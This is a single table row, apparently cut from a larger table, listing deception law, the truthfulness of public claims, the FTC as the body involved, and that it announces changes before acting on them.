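| Deception law | Truthfulness of public claims | The FTC | Announces the change before acting on it |
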